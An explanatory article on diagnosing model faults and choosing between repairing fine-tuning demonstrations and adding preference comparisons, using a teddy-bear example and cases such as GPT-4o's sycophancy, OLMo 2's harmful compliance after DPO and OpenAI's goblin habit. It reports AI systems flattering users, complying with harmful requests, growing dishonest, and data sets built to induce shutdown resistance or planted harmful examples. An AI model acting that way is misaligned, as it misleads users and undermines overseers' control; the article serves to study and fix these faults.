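| Which examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | 0.98 |

The ordinary score is a fair guide, with correlations of about 0.7 or more, but a developer who relies on it will sometimes pick the wrong model. When the runs use demonstrations from the same source, the loss on held-out demonstrations is about as good a guide as pass@64. However, this loss eventually rises when the model has seen the same examples too often, even while the test scores improve.

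These experiments covered only mathematics and GRPO, and Kang and colleagues leave DPO for later work. Only the Qwen runs started from a base model. The Llama and Mistral models in the table were instruction-tuned versions that had already had SFT from their developers, so their results show how much extra SFT helps. Still, the Zephyr results suggest that DPO has a similar problem.

### The order in recent open models

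Most developers who publish their recipes still start with SFT. Kang and colleagues describe the common order as SFT, then an optional round of DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they credit it to Tülu 3, a 2024 recipe. DPO strengthens particular behaviours, such as following instructions precisely, and the last stage improves reasoning. Some developers alternate between SFT and reinforcement learning or combine their losses, but in late 2025 Kang and colleagues judged that these alternatives had not replaced the standard order.

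A newer example is *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which documents open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Its developers tested DPO on fixed pairs, a version that adjusts for length, and online DPO, in which the model writes new answers during training. All these runs started from an SFT model, and the developers judged each by how much it changed that model's average score. They also compared ways of combining fixed and newly generated pairs, so they varied where the answers came from but kept SFT first.

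Verifiable rewards have largely replaced comparisons where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and code. Such a check is easy to repeat and isn't affected by a confident tone, though it may miss faults that nobody wrote a test for. DeepSeek used only these checks in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, but returned to human preferences in the last round to make the model more helpful and less harmful. Developers still depend on comparisons for qualities that no program can check directly, such as kindness.

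## When a model misbehaves, should its demonstrations be repaired or comparisons added?

A model's bad answer is evidence about its training data. If a model dismisses a question about a teddy bear, a contractor may have written demonstrations that do the same, or nobody may have written any about toys. The model may also be able to give a kind answer but give an unkind one too often, or preference training may have rewarded curt replies. Each cause needs a different repair, and adding comparisons is the obvious one only when the model can already give a kind answer but often doesn't.

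### Four causes and their signs

| Cause | Sampled answers | Demonstrations for similar prompts | Checkpoints | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstrations contain the fault | Bad about as often as in the data | Some have the same fault | Fault appears or grows with SFT | Rewrite or remove them |
| The demonstrations leave the situation out | Erratic, or consistently bad | Few or none | SFT doesn't prevent the fault | Add demonstrations |
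| The model ranks a good answer below a bad one | A mixture of good and bad | Sound | Good and bad answers both present after SFT | Add comparisons |
| The preference signal rewards the fault | Worse than before preference training | Sound | Fault appears or grows with preference training | Correct the labels or the reward |

A fault can have several of these causes at once, so a developer should treat the signs as clues and check them against each other.

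The first step is to sample many answers to the failing prompt. If a share $p$ of the model's answers is bad, the chance of seeing at least one bad answer among $n$ is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a fault appears in 7% of answers, a developer who samples ten answers has a 52% chance of seeing it, and one who samples fifty has a 97% chance. The developer should also vary the prompt, because a fault can depend on details that seem irrelevant.

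Suppose the developer samples 200 answers to the teddy bear prompt and 60 of them, or 30%, are dismissive. The other 140 are kind, so the model can already write a good reply, and random pairs of its answers would often contain one of each. Training on comparisons could therefore make the kind replies more likely, but sampling can't show whether the demonstrations caused the dismissive ones. An SFT model tends to reproduce the proportions in its demonstrations, so it would also give dismissive replies 30% of the time if 30% of the relevant demonstrations were dismissive.

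The next step is therefore to search the demonstrations by subject and tone, since the fault may come from prompts about other hobbies. If 90 of 300 demonstrations about toys and hobbies are dismissive replies from the same contractor, the fault is in the data. Someone else should rewrite those 90 replies, and the developer should check the contractor's other work. If all 300 are kind, comparisons are the better choice.

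If the search finds only two or three relevant demonstrations, the developer should write more. Some should answer prompts that call for caution, such as a question about giving a baby a teddy bear with loose button eyes. Otherwise the new examples could make the model too encouraging, just as one-sided safety examples can make it refuse harmless requests.

People who read through the demonstrations can miss the cause of the misbehaviour. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 sets of about 150 ordinary-looking demonstrations that change a model's behaviour elsewhere. Each set encourages one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. In a test on 64 of the sets, machine-learning researchers predicted the side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model reached 86%. Their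 method of finding these sets favoured data with unexpected effects, so a contractor's rudeness should be easier to spot, but a developer may do well to have a model read the data too.

### Before and after each stage

The developer should then give the same prompts to the base model, the SFT model and the model after preference training. Raschka, who writes tutorials on language models, recommends comparing the last two on the behaviour that preference training was meant to improve, and also on factual accuracy, length and needless refusals.

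In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found a fault this way in OLMo 2, a model whose developers published its training data and checkpoints. The SFT model almost never complied with a set of harmful requests. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter version complied 7.6% of the time when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Without that instruction, it still usually refused.

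Little in the standard test results suggested this fault. DPO had raised the model's score on school mathematics from 53.8% to 72.5% and cut needless refusals of safe requests from 14.4% to 6.8%. A safety test that used the harmful requests alone would also have missed it.

If dismissive replies about teddy bears rise from 5% after SFT to 30% after preference training, the comparisons are the likely cause. The developer can take the pairs in which exactly one answer is dismissive and count how often the dismissive one was preferred. If it was preferred in 240 of 400 pairs, the Bradley–Terry gap is $\log(240/160)$, about 0.41, in its favour. This count is only suggestive, because the dismissive answers might have been preferred for another reason, such as being more accurate.

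Counts of this kind have revealed problems in real data. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examined three public preference datasets and found that, in each, answers with particular biases were more common among the chosen answers than the rejected ones.

### An omitted dataset at Anthropic

In the system card for its Claude 4 models, a May 2025 report on their capabilities and safety, Anthropic described a serious fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4. They often followed harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text that a developer supplies at the start of a conversation. For example, when a system prompt cast the model as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, it tried to buy fentanyl and stolen identities in simulated environments.

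Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts, which fits the second cause in the table. It didn't think the omission was the only cause, so it didn't expect restoring the dataset to be enough, and fixing the problem took several kinds of changes to its fine-tuning. In a test where the model was told to help sell sham medical products, early versions complied almost every time, while the final version returned to the much lower rate of earlier Claude models.

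The system card doesn't specify whether the missing dataset contained demonstrations or comparisons, or how much each change helped. It gives a reason to check for missing data, but it can't show which kind of data works better.

### Thumbs up for flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

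OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen without any change to the main reward. Suppose it scores an honest answer 0.4 points above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings have a weight of 0.2, the honest answer leads by

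$$0.8 \times 0.4 - 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.20$$

With equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 0.10. The developer could add honest demonstrations before reinforcement learning, but that training would still push the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. Its behavioural evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the user trial instead. That trial had the same weakness as the new reward, since both relied on what users liked at the time. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.

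This diagnosis was OpenAI's early assessment. OpenAI said that memory and newer data may also have contributed, and it published no experiment that removed one change at a time. The case is good evidence that a feedback signal can reward a fault, but it doesn't show how much the thumbs-up data alone contributed.

### Goblins in the demonstrations

A case at OpenAI shows how a fault can move from the reward into the demonstrations. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched.

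The first useful clue was that goblin mentions were concentrated in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other ChatGPT responses. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with these words higher.

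This explained the habit in the Nerdy personality but not elsewhere. When OpenAI tracked the habit during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. Developers often reuse a model's answers as demonstrations, so a phrase that scores well under one reward can end up in the next model's SFT data, and correcting the reward then no longer removes the fault.

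OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. The filter needed some care because most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, so it added an instruction against the habit to the model's prompt in Codex, its programming tool.

The same thing could happen with the teddy bear reply. If a reward for brevity leads a model to give curt answers, and the developer later uses those answers as demonstrations, a search of the SFT data will find curt replies that no contractor wrote. The developer therefore needs to know where each demonstration came from.

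### Which examples caused it?

A keyword search can easily find "goblin" in a dataset, but there is no keyword for a dismissive tone or a tendency to comply with harmful requests. Researchers have therefore developed methods that rank training examples by their likely effect on a behaviour.

For OLMo 2, Xiao and Aranguri compared the model's internal activity on different answers. Let $\bar a(y)$ be the average activity of the SFT model as it processes answer $y$. The direction from a harmless answer to a harmful one is $v_{\text{fault}} = \bar a(y_{\text{harmful}}) - \bar a(y_{\text{harmless}})$, which they averaged over 150 prompts. For each preference pair, they calculated the direction from the rejected to the chosen answer, and scored the pair by the cosine similarity between the two directions:

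$$\text{score} = \cos\big(v_{\text{fault}},\; \bar a(y_w) - \bar a(y_l)\big)$$

A pair gets a high score if learning to prefer its chosen answer would move the model toward the fault. Many of the highest-scoring pairs were mislabelled. The chosen answer complied with a harmful request, and the rejected one refused. GPT-4o had graded the answers in this dataset, which came from 20 models.

To test whether these pairs caused the fault, the researchers removed them or swapped their labels and ran DPO again from the SFT model. They compared their ranking with two others, one based on gradients and one on a language model's ratings of how toxic each answer was. The table shows how often the retrained model complied with harmful requests. After ordinary DPO, the rate was 7.6%.

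| Ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.0% |
| Gradients | 3.8% | 5.8% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.5% | 3.6% | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Internal activity | 5.1% | 2.9% | 6.4% | 1.7% |

Ranking by internal activity worked best for the largest repairs, which changed about 8% of the 378,341 pairs. It also cost about \$30 in computing, compared with \$320 for gradients and \$500 for toxicity ratings. But asking another model which answers were toxic worked better for removing 3,000 pairs.

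Swapping labels reduced the fault most, but swapping random labels achieved nearly half of that reduction. Swapping also lowered the mathematics score from 72.5% to about 68% and increased needless refusals, while removing pairs did little damage. A developer should probably remove suspicious pairs first and swap labels only after checking them.

Removing all the pairs whose chosen answers came from four particular models worked even better, lowering the rate to 1.2% with a variant of the ranking. The researchers studied only one fault in one family of models, because few other developers publish the data needed to repeat the experiment.

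Recording the loss on each comparison during DPO is also an easy way to find labels that conflict with the rest of the data. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) compared similar records in Anthropic's public comparison data and flagged pairs of records whose labels seemed to conflict. A second check confirmed a contradiction in 41% of the flagged pairs, which exposed 3,873 flawed records. Filtering records individually missed over 99% of them. When the researchers trained a model on the data, the loss on the flawed records rose well above its starting value of 0.69, while the loss on clean records kept falling.

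### Persona vectors and planted faults

A developer may want to screen demonstrations before training a model on them. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed using persona vectors for this in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy, and developers can extract it automatically from a written description of the trait.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to screen demonstrations with a persona vector. For each demonstration, the developer measures how far the model's activity shifts along the vector compared with the base model's. A large shift suggests that training on the demonstration would strengthen the trait, even if a text-only filter does not flag it. Adding the vector during fine-tuning can also keep the trait from strengthening, because the model no longer has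 to move in that direction to fit the data.

Xiao and Aranguri report that, in the 2025 work, these measurements correlated strongly with later changes in behaviour. In the teddy bear case, a developer could build a vector for dismissiveness and use it to rank all the demonstrations, whatever their subject. But the developer has to name the trait first, and would not have known to look for OLMo 2's odd response to formatting instructions.

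Methods that trace a fault to individual examples can be very accurate when researchers planted the fault themselves. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, mixed a small number of harmful examples into ordinary fine-tuning data and ranked all the examples by how likely they were to have caused a harmful answer. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 98.8% of the top 250 examples were planted, compared with 24.0% for an older gradient method. However, the planted examples made the model misbehave almost every time, whereas real faults are often weaker and come from more varied data.

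In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much variety matters. They taught models invented facts and measured how many of the documents stating a fact each method could find. With one document per fact, TRAK, a widely used gradient method, found about 90% of them. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10%. Plain word matching did well throughout because the invented facts had distinctive names to match, which a dismissive tone doesn't have.

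Part of the difficulty comes from the ordinary training loss. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient of this loss is $1-p$ times as large as that of a loss based on the token's odds. If the model has learned a fact well and gives its key word a probability of 0.99, the gradient from that word is a hundredth of its size under the odds-based loss, and less relevant words can outweigh it. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, a simple method's success rate rose from 1% to 100% when Yu and colleagues used the odds and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. A contractor's bad habit could likewise appear in hundreds of demonstrations, though nobody knows whether this remedy works as well for habits as for facts.

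After finding the examples that influence a behaviour, developers still have to decide what to do with them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selected 2.5% of the SFT data in four models, based on each example's estimated influence on whether a model admits that a question has no answer. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting their answers changed the behaviour much more, and more than rewriting the same number of random examples did.

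So the developer in the teddy bear case should rewrite the contractor's 90 replies rather than just delete them, because deletion removes a bad influence but leaves fewer examples of how to answer such questions. In other cases, deletion can be enough. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) analysed 200 SFT examples for refusal behaviour, and retraining without the flagged examples improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on the full set.

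### Rewriting a bad answer into a pair

If the demonstrations are sound and the model still gives dismissive replies, the developer needs comparisons. The simplest method is to sample several answers and have someone choose between them. When the model rarely gives a good answer, the developer can use the Amidis' other method, in which a labeller rewrites a bad answer and the rewrite becomes the chosen answer.

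The rejected answer in such a pair is a mistake the model made, so training lowers the probability of something the model is likely to say. Starting from the model's draft should also be easier for the labeller than writing a demonstration from scratch.

The risk is that every chosen answer now comes from a person and every rejected one from the model. Suppose a reward model scores answers by kindness and by how much they resemble the labeller's style, with weights $a$ and $b$. If each rewrite adds one unit of both, the gap between the two answers is always

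$$a \cdot 1 + b \cdot 1 = a + b$$

A gap of 2 could mean that the reward model has learned only kindness ($a = 2$, $b = 0$), only style ($a = 0$, $b = 2$) or some of each, since the pairs fit all of these equally well. If the labeller likes exclamation marks and lists of three activities, the language model may start to use them everywhere and remain unkind.

This kind of mistake happens in practice. Xiao and Aranguri found that OLMo 2 had also learned from DPO to bold titles and write longer replies to greetings such as "Hi". Raschka therefore recommends pairs that differ mainly in the quality the developer wants to change.

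For the teddy bear reply, a light edit would keep the sentence's length and plain tone but suggest taking the bear on a picnic. However, DPO can make both answers less likely when they are nearly identical, so the developer should watch the chosen answers' probabilities. Using several labellers and adding pairs in which the model wrote both answers would also help keep the model from learning the style of the corrections. The model could write the correction itself, with a person checking that it is kind. To check whether training has changed the model's style, the developer can compare the length and formatting of its answers to unrelated prompts before and after.

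### Treating the symptom

A general objection to adding comparisons is that penalising a visible fault may leave its cause in place. The model stops giving the bad answer in the situations the pairs cover, but can still give it when the prompt changes or after further training.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found evidence for this in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They used DPO to make it less toxic, then examined its internal activity. The model had kept the ability to write toxic text but learned to bypass it, and the researchers could easily restore the toxic behaviour. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examined four models, including GPT-2, and found that one proposed explanation, that DPO works mainly by reducing the activity of a few "toxic neurons", is incomplete. This makes the mechanism less certain but doesn't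 show that DPO removes the ability.

The case for repairing demonstrations is strongest when they contain the fault, because preference training usually takes the SFT model as its reference. Suppose that model gives dismissive replies to 30% of questions about teddy bears and 30% of questions about knitting. If the reward model learns to score kind replies about teddy bears one point higher than dismissive ones, the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta = 1$ is dismissive 14% of the time on that topic. If the reward model scores kind and dismissive replies about knitting equally, the rate there stays at 30%, and the KL penalty discourages any change. Rewriting the dismissive demonstrations would address both topics.

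Demonstrations can also reduce a misbehaviour without removing its cause. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 sometimes hallucinated details from a fictional scenario in Anthropic's research, including a chicken company called Jones Foods. Anthropic traced this to about 150,000 transcripts from the research, which were in the model's pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fiction. It then trained the model on prompts from the research with responses based on the behaviour of an older, unaffected model. This largely fixed the problem but didn't eliminate it, and Anthropic planned to mark future transcripts so that it could exclude them from pretraining.

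Repeating pretraining to remove one odd habit would be extremely expensive, so treating the symptom was reasonable. A prompt that forbids the behaviour is even cheaper and takes effect immediately, so OpenAI used one against both sycophancy and goblins while it worked on other repairs.

Removing the cause of misbehavior can also have drawbacks. Anthropic found that training on business skills and on resisting hostile AI agents had contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7. The company left this training out of the next version, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the new model's system card, says that honesty improved considerably but that the model became somewhat worse at resisting prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the material it reads. Mowshowitz thinks the missing training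 was the likely reason.

The failing prompt is a poor test of any repair, because even a superficial fix will usually work on that prompt. The teddy bear developer should also sample answers about knitting, model railways and imaginary friends, and sample them again after any later round of training.
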